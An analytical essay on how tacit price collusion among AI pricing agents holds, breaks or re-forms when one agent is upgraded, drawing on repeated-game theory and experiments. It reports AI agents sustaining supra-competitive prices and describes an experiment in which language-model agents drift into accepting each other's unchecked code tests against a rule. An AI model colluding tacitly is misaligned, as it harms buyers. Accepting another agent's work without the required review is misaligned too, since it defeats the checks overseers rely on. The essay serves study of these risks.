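# What happens to tacit arrangements among AI agents when one of them is upgraded

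## What is a tacit arrangement, and what changes when one agent is upgraded?

A tacit arrangement is a stable pattern of mutual restraint, or of dividing gains, that rests on expectations rather than explicit agreement. Economists know it best from markets where a few firms keep prices high without discussing them. Software now sets many of those prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 sellers were using algorithms to price about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Some businesses have since given the task to large language models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions one case, Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop.

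Suppose four online shops sell similar kettles, and an AI agent sets each shop's price every morning. After some months, all four prices are well above the level that competition would produce, though nobody arranged this. Each agent has a record of past prices in which the others matched every cut within a day or two, so none of them cuts. Then one owner upgrades their agent, replacing the model or algorithm that runs it with a more capable version, while the other agents, the incumbents, stay as they are. The new model might undercut the others at once because it calculates that they react slowly. It might work out why the price is high and leave it there. Or it might never receive the price record and choose its starting price without it. The incumbents will respond using rules and expectations they formed while competing with the old agent.

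### How restraint holds without an agreement

If the shops competed for only one day, each could gain by pricing slightly below the rest, and prices would fall until no shop could do better by changing its own price alone. A set of choices with that property is called a Nash equilibrium, and the price in this equilibrium is the competitive price. The monopoly price is higher and maximises the sellers' combined profit.

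The shops play a repeated game, meaning that they play the same one-day game over and over, and today's price can depend on what happened earlier. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain how repetition makes restraint possible. Each firm expects that if it undercuts the others, they will retaliate and it will lose more than it gained. Firms can hold these expectations without communicating. Cartel law requires some form of agreement, so it is hard to apply to this kind of restraint. The competition lawyer Petit (2015) wants to close that gap in *Re-Pricing Through Disruption in Tacitly Collusive Oligopolies*.

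A trigger strategy is a rule under which sellers cooperate until one of them deviates, and then punish the deviation. Under the harshest version, grim trigger, all sellers return to the competitive price permanently after a single deviation. Under milder versions, they punish for a while and then go back to the high price. The effect of a threatened punishment depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a euro of profit next period is worth 90 cents now, and a euro two periods away is worth 81 cents. Sellers can sustain the high price only if the discount factor is high enough.

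The threat must also be credible. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that once a firm has deviated, the others must still have an interest in punishing it, even though doing so usually costs them money too. An upgraded agent that predicts its rivals better than its predecessor did may find that they would not carry out the threat.

According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in the same repeated game. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory does little to predict which of these a given industry will reach. The arrangement a group settles on depends heavily on its history, which a new agent replacing an old one has not experienced.

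### The logit pricing market

Many of the experiments on this subject use one simulated market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it to study learning algorithms, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark in the field. Each seller offers one product of quality 2 that costs 1 to make. Buyers choose among the products or buy nothing, an option with value 0. With n sellers, seller i's share of the buyers is

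qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + … + exp((2 − pₙ)/0.25))

and its profit per period is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ. Economists call this logit demand. Each product has a weight that shrinks as its price rises, buying nothing has a weight of 1, and buyers divide in proportion to the weights. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers; the closer it is to zero, the more of them a small price gap moves. At a price of 2.05 a product's weight is about 0.8, and at 1.50 it is about 7.4, so a moderate cut wins a large part of the market.

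In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) computed the benchmarks for four sellers. The table adds the case where one seller departs from the arrangement. Consumer surplus is the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay.

| | All at the competitive price | All at the monopoly price | One seller cuts to 1.50, three stay at the monopoly price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.50 and 2.05 |
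| Profit per seller | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.34 for the cutter, 0.08 for each of the others |
| Share who buy nothing | 2% | 24% | 9% |
| Consumer surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

(The last two entries in the right-hand column follow from the demand formula; the other figures are Lee's.)

The seller that cuts its price gains 0.14 in the first period. If the others respond with grim trigger, it then earns 0.12 less in every later period than if it had kept its price. Every agent in this market faces this trade-off, whatever software runs it.

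With two sellers in place of four, the competitive price rises to about 1.47 and the monopoly price falls to about 1.93, so raw prices from different experiments do not compare. Researchers therefore use a collusion index, on which 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 the monopoly outcome. It comes in two forms:

profit index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

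price index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

Calvano and colleagues use the profit form, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use the price form. The two can give very different results. If all four sellers charge 3.00, most customers leave, and each seller earns about 0.03. The price index is then 2.3 and the profit index is −0.4, which on its own would look like fierce competition. Lee reports both for this reason. Neither index shows how profit is divided among the sellers. In the right-hand column of the table, the profit index is about 0.53, which would usually be read as substantial collusion, although three of the four sellers earn slightly less than they would under open competition. To find out whether an upgrade left the incumbents worse off, one has to look at each seller's profit.

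### Q-learning, and what a trained pair has learned

The sellers in many of these experiments use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and updates it from experience. In Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, the situation is the pair of prices from the last period and the action is one of 15 prices, so each seller's table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After setting a price, the algorithm adds the profit it just earned to the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. It then replaces the old estimate for that price with a weighted average, which in the main experiment gives the new sum 15% of the weight and the old estimate 85%. The algorithm picks prices at random at first, then increasingly often picks the price with the highest value in its table. Learning is slow because the algorithm updates one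 cell at a time, and at mid-range settings a pair took about 850,000 periods to settle. By then the profit index averaged 0.85 in the main two-seller experiment, and it was 0.56 with four sellers. Bichler and colleagues caution that there is little evidence that real businesses price with Q-learning, so these results are better evidence of what can happen than of what does happen in real markets.

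Researchers dispute whether such high prices depend on a threat. Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut too, and in most cases both returned to the old price within five to seven periods. They read this as punishment, and reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by such a scheme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern, but they got the same drop and recovery when they forced a price *increase*, which is odd for a rule meant to deter undercutting.

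The more useful part of their paper for understanding upgrades is its distinction between an individual strategy, which an agent carries with it, and a joint convention, which exists only within the pair. If the four kettle sellers hold individual strategies, three quarters of the arrangement remains after one of them changes its model. If they hold a joint convention, the old agent's part of it is lost when that agent is replaced, and the remaining sellers' prices may make no sense to anyone else.

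### What the upgrade may change

A newer model can differ from the old one in several ways at once, and these differences may not all push the arrangement in the same direction.

An upgrade can make an agent react faster. An agent that reprices every hour, among rivals that reprice once a day, can undercut them and profit for most of a day before they respond. It can also punish a rival's undercutting sooner, which makes undercutting less attractive to everyone else.

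Foresight is how far ahead an agent weighs the consequences of a price. An agent with a discount factor of zero has no reason to hold back from undercutting, and when Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, their profit index dropped to 0.16. Replacing a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted one could therefore steady a price. With language models, some of the foresight comes from the instructions. Keppo and colleagues made their agents patient or impatient by telling them over what horizon to maximise profit. An owner who changes the model but keeps the prompt leaves those instructions unchanged.

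An agent that predicts its rivals better can find a price cut that the incumbents will not respond to. It can also foresee and avoid a price war, so we cannot tell from better prediction alone whether prices will rise or fall.

How much past play an agent remembers limits which deviations it can punish, and an algorithm with no memory cannot respond to any. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms remember one period. Lee's language-model agents see the last 20 periods, plus a plan and an insight of at most 40 words each that they wrote the period before. A longer memory makes it easier to tell a single odd price from repeated undercutting.

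Models also differ in disposition, which is how inclined they are to cooperate, lead, undercut or keep their word, and this is distinct from capability, which is how well they can plan and predict. Lee took the cheapest model from each of four providers to keep them close in scale and cost, yet two of them differed in the first period, before there were any rival prices to react to. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Disposition is the main reason to be careful in reading the evidence on upgrades. A new version may be both more capable and more inclined to undercut, so if prices then fall, the added capability may have played no part. Keppo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by varying patience, access to rivals' past prices, type of algorithm and model size one at a time, whereas a commercial upgrade may change several things at once.

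### What happens to the record

The owner also decides, perhaps without noticing, what information about the past the new model receives. In the simplest case, the new model inherits the history. Lee's agents carry their notes from period to period, and a note might contain an instruction to hold the price at 2.10 and match any rival that drops below 2.00. A new model that inherits this note also inherits its predecessor's policy. A Q-learning seller may leave less that its successor can use. Any successor can see last period's prices, but one with a different design may have no use for the old algorithm's table of values.

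If the owner wipes the history, the new agent is fully a newcomer, with no past in the group, while the incumbents remember everything. If everyone upgrades at once, for instance because all four shops rent their agents from a vendor that updates them on the same night, no incumbent is left to teach or enforce the old pattern. The pattern can then survive only in the records or in the new model's own disposition.

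*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) separates several of these cases experimentally. Two language-model agents each test a different piece of code for bugs, then accept or reject the other's testing work. They are forbidden to accept work without seeing its complete log, but the channel between them is too narrow to send one, and the reward favours acceptance. Pairs still drift into accepting each other's work. Once a pair has done so twice, Cahyono saves the transcript and resumes it under different conditions: nobody replaced, one agent's memory wiped so that a fresh agent faces a partner that remembers, both memories wiped, or only part of the memory removed. Because the branches share the same history, any difference between them comes from the intervention and the randomness of the models' output. In some runs the fresh agent is a different model, but no branch gives a different model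 the old agent's record, as happens when an owner switches models and keeps the log.

### Break, escalate or re-form

An arrangement breaks when the agents stop holding back. In the four-seller market, prices would fall towards 1.33 and stay there, with each seller earning about 0.08. An arrangement escalates when each move draws a larger response. Sellers would answer each price cut with a deeper one, pushing prices below the competitive level and perhaps below the unit cost of 1, where every sale loses money. An arrangement re-forms when prices settle again above the competitive level, though the price may be different and the sellers may divide the gains differently. For example, if three incumbents tolerate a newcomer that stays a few cents below them, the newcomer has joined an arrangement on better terms than theirs.

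All three have counterparts among human firms. Petit describes two imaginary brewers who both charge 10 dollars a gallon when the government introduces a tax of 3 dollars. If both move to 13 dollars, they have restored their restraint at a new price. If one absorbs part of the tax, it takes customers from the other and their understanding starts to break down. Firms can make the first outcome more likely, for example by announcing in the press that they intend to pass on the tax and expect the industry to follow. Among Petit's real cases, a 30% rise in Spanish cigarette taxes in 2006 set off a price war, and so did the entry of the operator Free into the French mobile market in 2011. Neither is a close match for an upgrade, which changes one existing member and which the others may not know about. The tax hit every seller openly and at the same time, and Free was an additional competitor.

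During a price war, it is hard to tell whether the arrangement has broken or will recover. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms usually recovered from a forced price cut in five to seven periods, so an observer who stopped watching after three would have recorded a break. Researchers therefore need a cutoff. Cahyono counts a pair's pattern as re-formed if both agents accept each other's work in two of the next five episodes, which makes the result easy to check but excludes any pair that needs longer.

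Few studies follow an arrangement through an actual swap. Most compare groups with different members, such as four copies of one model against two copies each of two models, and keep each group's members fixed throughout. Experiments of this type, including Keppo and colleagues' and Lee's, can show whether unlike agents can build an arrangement together, but not whether an existing arrangement would survive the arrival of an unlike agent. Survival could be easier than building an arrangement from scratch, because the newcomer may be able to join incumbents who already hold a high price. It could also be harder if the incumbents' expectations fit the departed agent so closely that agents with no shared history would have done better.

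When a price arrangement breaks, buyers gain and sellers lose. In Lee's market, consumer surplus rises from 0.36 at the monopoly price to 1.02 at the competitive price, while the four sellers' combined profit falls from 0.80 to 0.33. Buyers gain more than sellers lose because people who had been going without the product now buy it. If the arrangement instead re-forms at about the old price with a larger share for the upgraded seller, that seller gains at the incumbents' expense and buyers are roughly as well off as before. Outside pricing, the effect of a break depends on what the restraint was for. In Cahyono's experiment, a break helps whoever relies on the code checks. But when agents tacitly limit their requests to keep a shared server usable, a break hurts everyone who needs the server.

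## When does repeated-game theory say an upgrade breaks an arrangement?

In the standard models of repeated games, a fixed set of players keeps up its restraint as long as certain conditions hold. None of these models includes an upgrade, so applying them to one requires asking which of those conditions the new agent would change.

### How patient the sellers have to be

Suppose that the sellers play grim trigger, so a single undercut ends the arrangement for good. Let C be a seller's profit per period while the arrangement holds, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, N its profit at the competitive price and δ its discount factor. A seller that never undercuts earns C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) today. A seller that undercuts now earns D once and N from then on, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying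 both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The numerator is the seller's gain in the period when it undercuts, and the denominator is how far its profit then falls once the others retaliate. More generally, the economist James Friedman proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the one-shot Nash equilibrium does, as restated in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986).

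In Lee's four-seller market, C is about 0.201 at the monopoly price and N is about 0.082. When three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth does best by undercutting them at about 1.61, which earns it 0.355. The threshold is therefore about 0.56. If a period is a day, only a very short-sighted agent would fall below it.

Finding a better undercut changes the threshold very little. For an agent that had found only the cut to 1.50, which earns 0.34, the threshold would be 0.54. Replacing it with an agent that finds the best cut raises the threshold by about 0.02. An upgrade that only improves this calculation is therefore unlikely to break the arrangement, unless the old agent had not found any profitable undercut.

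### Hidden cuts and faster detection

The calculation so far gives the undercutter one period before the others respond. If they take k periods, it earns D for all k of them, and the same algebra gives

δᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

At a discount factor of 0.95 per period, the left side is 0.569 for a lag of 11 periods and 0.540 for a lag of 12, so the arrangement survives a lag of 11 periods but not 12. The table shows this calculation for lower common prices, using the same demand formula.

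| Common price | Profit per seller | Profit from the best undercut | Discount factor needed if rivals react after one period | Longest lag the arrangement survives at 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.20 | 0.355 | 0.56 | 11 periods |
| 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.245 | 0.40 | 17 periods |
| 1.60 | 0.14 | 0.164 | 0.26 | 26 periods |

An upgrade can lengthen the lag by hiding the undercutting. Suppose the new kettle agent keeps its posted price the same but sends discount codes to shoppers who are about to buy. The other agents watch only posted prices, so nobody notices until their owners see that sales have dropped two weeks later. The monopoly price can no longer hold, even though nobody has become less patient. The sellers could still sustain a price of 1.80 or 1.60, so the arrangement might re-form at a lower price.

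Repricing more often does not lengthen the lag by itself, because the lag depends on how often the incumbents check prices.

An upgrade can also shorten the lag, and one fast agent may be enough to do so. Suppose all four sellers used to take 12 days to notice a price cut, which is too slow to sustain the monopoly price. The upgraded agent now notices the next day and drops its price to 1.33, while the other two sellers are still at 2.05. The undercutter's profit falls from 0.355 to about 0.13. Even at its best price, it earns about 0.16, less than the 0.20 it gave up by undercutting. The upgraded agent earns 0.22 when it retaliates, so its threat to do so is credible. It now deters the other three sellers from undercutting, but they still take 12 days to notice its own cuts, so the arrangement is still vulnerable to undercutting by the upgraded agent.

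### When one seller is less patient than the rest

The condition has to hold for each seller separately. If it fails for one, that seller undercuts the others, and under grim trigger the arrangement ends. *Collusion among asymmetric firms* (Harrington, 1989) studies sellers with different discount factors, and *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006) uses a simple version of the problem in which sellers offer identical products and the cheapest one gets every buyer. A seller with market share s can earn that share of the monopoly profit in every period, or take nearly all of it once by charging slightly less. It keeps its price up only if s ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is its discount factor. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 therefore needs at least 5% of the market, while one with a discount factor of 0.40 needs at least 60%.

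If four sellers have equal shares of 25%, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.75. An upgraded agent with a factor of 0.40 would therefore break this arrangement, however patient the incumbents are. But if the three incumbents have factors of 0.90, each would settle for a 10% share. They could give the impatient seller 60% and keep about 13% each, and nobody would gain by undercutting. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, prove that when shares can shift in this kind of market, n sellers can sustain the monopoly price if and only if their average discount factor exceeds (n − 1)/n. With four sellers the threshold is 0.75, and the average in the example is 0.775.

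So one unwilling member is enough to break an arrangement with fixed shares, but incumbents may be able to keep it cooperating if they can give up market share. The arrangement then re-forms on worse terms for them, and the upgraded agent gains from being impatient, even if it is no better at pricing. Obara and Zincenko's firms divide the market by talking to each other, which agents in a tacit arrangement cannot do. Price leadership may partly replace this communication. In *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, Liu (2024) finds that price leadership makes collusion easier to sustain, with the impatient firms starting with the largest share and gradually ceding it to the patient ones.

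In Keppo and colleagues' theoretical model, each of two sellers can charge only a common high price or the competitive price. Under that restriction, unequal patience makes restraint harder to sustain, and prices in their language-model experiments fell when patience was unequal. Unequal access to data also raises the patience required, because a seller that cannot reliably detect undercutting cannot credibly threaten to punish it. If an upgrade gives only one agent better market data, the arrangement is vulnerable because the others may be unable to punish undercutting.

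Incumbents may also not know how patient a newcomer is. *Faking patience with tacit collusion* models two firms that don't know each other's discount factors, in a market that switches at random between two states with different incentives to collude. A moderately patient firm, which would cooperate in only one of the states, has an incentive to pretend to be patient and profit from undercutting later. This incentive prevents or delays collusion when firms strongly believe that their rival is patient. An upgraded agent's cooperation in its first weeks is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when undercutting becomes more profitable.

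### How an innocent move can start a price war

Restraint can also fail when nobody undercuts. In the model in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on their combined output and random changes in demand. A low price could come from weak demand or a rival's overproduction. The firms hold back as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below that level, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then return to restraint. In one numerical illustration, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the industry has about one war a year. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

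In this model, each firm can work out that its rivals did not cheat, but it joins the price war anyway, because overproducing would carry no penalty if the firms let low prices pass. But Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which the firms have accurate expectations of each other. An upgrade can break that assumption, because the incumbents still expect the old agent's behavior. If the new agent tries a wider range of prices in its first weeks, or clears old stock with a weekend sale, incumbents may mistake this for undercutting and retaliate.

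If the new agent's habits double the weekly chance of a false alarm from 2.5% to 5%, then by a rough calculation the average time between price wars falls from 40 weeks to 20, and the industry spends a third of its time in price wars rather than a fifth. Every seller then gains less from restraint, so undercutting becomes more attractive.

This explains how an escalation might start, but not why it would grow, since price wars in Green and Porter's model have a fixed length. For the war to grow, the newcomer would have to treat the retaliation as an attack and respond with a deeper price cut. It might well do that if it has never seen the incumbents return to a high price after a war.

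More frequent monitoring can make cooperation harder, as Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) show in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. They compare three changes: a lower interest rate (which makes the partners more patient), a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before information arrives. If the partners observe each other's actions perfectly, all three have the same effect. If they see only imperfect signals, a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two changes reduce the possibilities for cooperation when the interest rate is already low.

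Sellers that act on each report as it arrives can punish honest rivals too often. Suppose a weekly sales report looks suspicious 10% of the time when a rival is honest and 30% of the time when it is cheating. Sellers that retaliate after every suspicious report punish an honest rival one week in ten. If they instead collect ten reports and retaliate only when at least four look suspicious, they punish an honest rival after about 1.3% of ten-week blocks, and catch a rival that cheats every week after 35% of them. An upgraded agent that responds at once to every weak sign loses the accuracy gained by combining reports. In the kettle market, fast detection helped because the agent could see the rival's actual price.

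When prices are secret, the threat of a general price war may not sustain collusion. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) considers firms that see each other's sales but not each other's prices, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. For a class of markets with identical firms, it shows that punishments that treat every firm alike cannot sustain any collusion. A scheme can work if firms that sell more than their quota compensate those that sell less, but tacitly colluding agents would find such payments hard to arrange. An upgrade that moves a seller from posted prices to secret personal offers could therefore remove the information the arrangement depended on.

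### How the division of gains can change

An upgrade may change what each seller gets from an arrangement, even when every seller still prefers it to none. Economists often analyse such divisions with the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no arrangement. When they are dividing a fixed total, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted.

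Suppose two sellers can earn 10 together, or 3 each without an arrangement (the disagreement point). They split the surplus of 4 equally, so each gets 3 + 2 = 5. One seller then upgrades to an agent that would do much better in open competition, which moves the disagreement point to (5, 1). The surplus is still 4, but the upgraded seller now gets 5 + 2 = 7 and the incumbent gets 1 + 2 = 3. The upgraded seller can get this larger share without starting a price war, as long as both sides expect that it would win one.

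Greater patience does not reliably bring a larger share. Andersson reports that Harrington applied the Nash solution to two sellers and found an equal division whenever both discount factors were above 0.5, however much they differed. In that model, a seller's patience multiplies all its payoffs by the same factor, and rescaling one side's payoffs does not change the Nash solution. Andersson considers this result surprising and instead has the sellers take turns making offers. Patience then has opposing effects, because a patient seller can hold out for a better offer, but an impatient one needs a larger share to keep it from undercutting.

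Under Andersson's formulas, a seller with a discount factor of 0.30 gets about 70% of the market against an incumbent with a factor of 0.95, because it would undercut the incumbent if it got less. If the seller's owner replaces it with a more far-sighted agent whose factor is 0.90, the seller's share drops to about a third, so in this model the upgrade helps the incumbent.

Tacit sellers may also be unable to carry out an unequal division. If they all charge the same price for similar products, they get similar sales, and an equal split is the only one available. In the earlier example, the upgraded seller would then get 5 from the arrangement and would leave once it could earn more than that alone. If it can earn 5.5 alone and the incumbent 1, the arrangement fails even though the two would together earn 3.5 more by keeping it. Harrington (2016) describes a similar difficulty among medical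 providers who tried to coordinate on a price for flu vaccine. At every common price, some of them would have earned less than under competition. Some trade associations avoid the problem by asking members only to stay above a minimum price, so members can charge different amounts.

Sellers could also take turns being the cheaper one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) makes a related point about states that dispute a territory they cannot divide. They could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting, but neither can be sure the loser would accept the result. Each seller would likewise have to trust the other to raise its price when its turn ended.

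Disputes over the division have ended many human cartels. Andersson quotes a survey by Levenstein and Suslow, who found that about a quarter of cartel episodes ended because of bargaining problems, and that these problems were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine collusion. Most of the firms in those cartels could meet and negotiate. Agents that can only signal through prices have fewer ways to settle a disagreement, though the survey does not cover them.

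### When incumbents see the upgrade coming

If incumbents expect a rival to become stronger, they may do better to act first. Powell analyses this problem for two sides that divide a stream of benefits and cannot make binding promises. Either side can fight to secure a share, but fighting destroys part of the total. Let B be the value of everything there is to divide, and let M₁ and M₂ be what each side can secure by fighting. If side 1 is about to become stronger, peace breaks down when

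δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left-hand side measures the shift in power, and the right-hand side is the bargaining surplus. The stronger side 1 will become, the less it can credibly promise to leave for side 2, because it will never accept less than it could get by fighting. If what it can promise is too small, side 2 prefers to fight before the shift happens.

We can apply this roughly to the bargaining example by treating the payoffs as totals over the whole future and ignoring discounting. The upgrade raises what one seller can secure from 3 to 5. That shift of 2 is smaller than the surplus of 4, so the incumbent has no reason to strike first. The upgraded seller can credibly leave the incumbent up to 5, while fighting now would bring the incumbent only 3. If the upgrade instead raised what the seller can secure to 8, the seller could credibly leave at most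 2, and the incumbent would do better to fight at once.

The comparison with war is imperfect, because fighting in Powell's model fixes the division for good, while a price cut brings a profit only until the others respond. An expected upgrade can still weaken the threat of punishment. If the incumbents are certain that the arrangement will end on a known date, they all undercut on the last day because they have no future cooperation to lose. The same reasoning then applies to the day before, and so on back to the present. Fudenberg and Maskin cite the best-known case, the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end, where the only equilibrium is to defect in every period. They also show that even a small chance that a player is "irrational" in the right way can restore cooperation in a long but finite game, so the unravelling is not inevitable.

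An uncertain upgrade date is much less damaging. If an upgrade arrives and ends the arrangement with probability h in each period, a seller acts as if its discount factor were δ(1 − h). With δ = 0.95, the four sellers can sustain the monopoly price as long as h is below about 41%, provided they respond to undercutting after one period. If they take seven periods to respond, the limit falls to about 3%. An arrangement whose members react slowly could therefore break down merely because they expect an upgrade soon.

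### Why the theory cannot predict the new arrangement

Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem covers a wider range of outcomes than grim trigger does. Under the theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the minimum the others can force on it. With more than two players, this also requires a technical condition that lets the group reward those who carry out punishments. In the four-seller market, the minimum that the others can force on a seller is close to zero, because three sellers can push the fourth's profit down by charging almost nothing. The theorem therefore allows equilibria in which an incumbent earns less than the 0.08 it would get under ordinary competition.

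Even with grim trigger alone, a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Suppose the three incumbents keep their price at 2.05 after an upgrade and tolerate a price of 1.90 from the upgraded seller. The upgraded seller then earns 0.27 per period and each incumbent earns 0.17, which the incumbents will accept if their discount factor is at least 0.63. If they tolerate 1.70, the upgraded seller earns 0.35 and each incumbent earns 0.13, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.77. At 0.95, both arrangements are equilibria, as are the old equal arrangement and permanent competition.

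The theory gives no basis for choosing among them. In an equilibrium, the players' expectations are already consistent with one another, and an upgrade makes them inconsistent. The outcome then depends on how the new agent and the incumbents learn about each other, which these models leave out.

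## Does the more sophisticated player gain from its advantage?

Grim trigger and the folk theorem assume that all sellers are equally able to devise and carry out a strategy. An upgrade can make one of them better at both. Theorists have studied unequal players since the 1980s, and in several of their models the weaker player does at least as well as the stronger one. The players in these models are unequal from the start, so the models show what outcomes an upgraded agent and an incumbent could reach, but not how they would get there from an existing arrangement.

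Much of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In the version used here, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. For two kettle sellers, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other seller.

### When players cannot count to the last round

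A simple way to model limited ability is to treat each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Grim trigger needs two states. It cooperates in the first until the other player defects, then switches to the second and defects forever.

Suppose two grim-trigger automata play exactly 100 rounds. They cooperate throughout and earn 300 each. A player that defected only in the last round would earn 302, but it would need 100 states to identify that round. With fewer states it would have to defect earlier, and the retaliation would cancel the gain. The two players can cooperate because neither can count to 100, whereas players without such limits would defect from the first round.

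The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can survive even if the automata have many more states than there are rounds, as long as the number of states grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. In his equilibrium, the players begin by exchanging a coded sequence of moves, and remembering the code uses up the states they would need to count the rounds.

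A later result in Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* applies more directly to upgrades. In a long game, near-full cooperation remains possible as long as the smaller automaton is limited in size, however large the other one is. That possibility disappears if both are exponentially large relative to the number of rounds. So upgrading one player leaves a cooperative equilibrium available, but upgrading both can remove it. Even when only one player is upgraded, the old strategies may fail. In the 100-round example, a player upgraded to 100 states would defect in the last round, raising its own payoff by 2 and lowering its partner's by 3.

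### Punishments that nobody uses

Limits on complexity can also make cooperation harder. Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) studies a game with no last round in which players prefer automata with fewer states, but only when this doesn't lower their average payoff.

Two grim-trigger players never enter their punishment state, so each can save money by deleting it. But a player can safely exploit an opponent that has no punishment state. Rubinstein proved that steady cooperation cannot be a solution of this game. Either both players always defect, or they reach some form of turn-taking in which one defects while the other cooperates. With the payoffs used here, turn-taking would earn them a total of 5 per round, compared with 6 for steady cooperation. A threat can survive only if the states used to carry it out also have some use in normal play.

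A punishment rule adds only a few states for an agent to store, so an owner is unlikely to delete it to save space. It could still disappear during an upgrade. If the old kettle agent had a rule for matching price cuts and no rival had cut its price for two years, the rule would look like dead code, and tests on recent data would not reveal its removal. The price would stay high until another seller cut its price and the upgraded agent did not respond.

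### How large an advantage has to be

In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) asked how many more states than its opponent a player needs to profit from the difference. The analysis starts with zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player can break even on average by choosing at random, but it can lose every round if its opponent can predict its choices.

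An automaton with n states can follow a randomly chosen sequence that repeats every n rounds. There are 2ⁿ such sequences, or about a thousand for 10 states and about a million for 20. To exploit this player, the opponent has to identify its sequence, and an automaton with only a few times as many states cannot keep track of enough possibilities. Ben-Porath proved that if the larger automaton's size is polynomial in the smaller one's (its square or cube, for example), the advantage vanishes as both grow. An exponentially larger automaton does gain. In Neyman's proof, it guesses the opponent's next n moves and starts again whenever a guess fails. Against a 10-state player in matching pennies, each attempt has at least a 1 in 10,240 chance of locking into a winning cycle.

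In two-player games in general, a less-than-exponential difference in size does not change the folk theorem's range of equilibrium outcomes in the limit. In the logit pricing market, even an exponential advantage would not make punishment harsher, because rivals hurt a seller most by charging almost nothing, whatever price the seller sets.

A modest upgrade could still be useful despite these results. Ben-Porath measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states it needs while it runs, which leaves out the difficulty of choosing it. A more capable model might find a better strategy that is no more complex than the old one.

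### The tyranny of the weak

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Gilboa and Samet show how a limited player can profit from an unlimited opponent's ability to adapt. The limited player is a connected automaton, meaning its opponent can always steer it from any state to any other.

Because the automaton is connected, the stronger player can experiment without doing lasting damage. It can learn how the automaton behaves and then settle into the pattern that scores best against it. Over an infinite game, the losses from experimenting average out to zero, so this strategy does at least as well as any other against every connected automaton. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. But it makes the stronger player predictable. The weaker player knows that its opponent will end up playing the best reply, so it can choose an automaton to which the best reply also benefits the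 weaker player.

For example, suppose the automaton defects in one round and cooperates in the next, and moves on from its defecting round only when the other player cooperates. If the other player defects in a cooperative round, the automaton defects until that player has cooperated twice, then starts the pattern again. This takes four states. The stronger player has these options, among others:

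| What the stronger player does | Its average payoff | The automaton's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates in every round | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Defects only when the automaton's pattern reaches its cooperative round | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Defects in every round | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unlimited player's best response is to cooperate in every round, even though the automaton defects in half of them. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail. It works because the automaton cannot change its strategy. If the weaker player were forgetful but could still choose its best move each round, the unlimited player would have less reason to accept its terms. Blackmail also requires the automaton to have something to withhold, which it lacks in a repeated zero-sum game. Gilboa and Samet find that the unlimited player can then push the automaton's long-run payoff down to the least it can guarantee itself.

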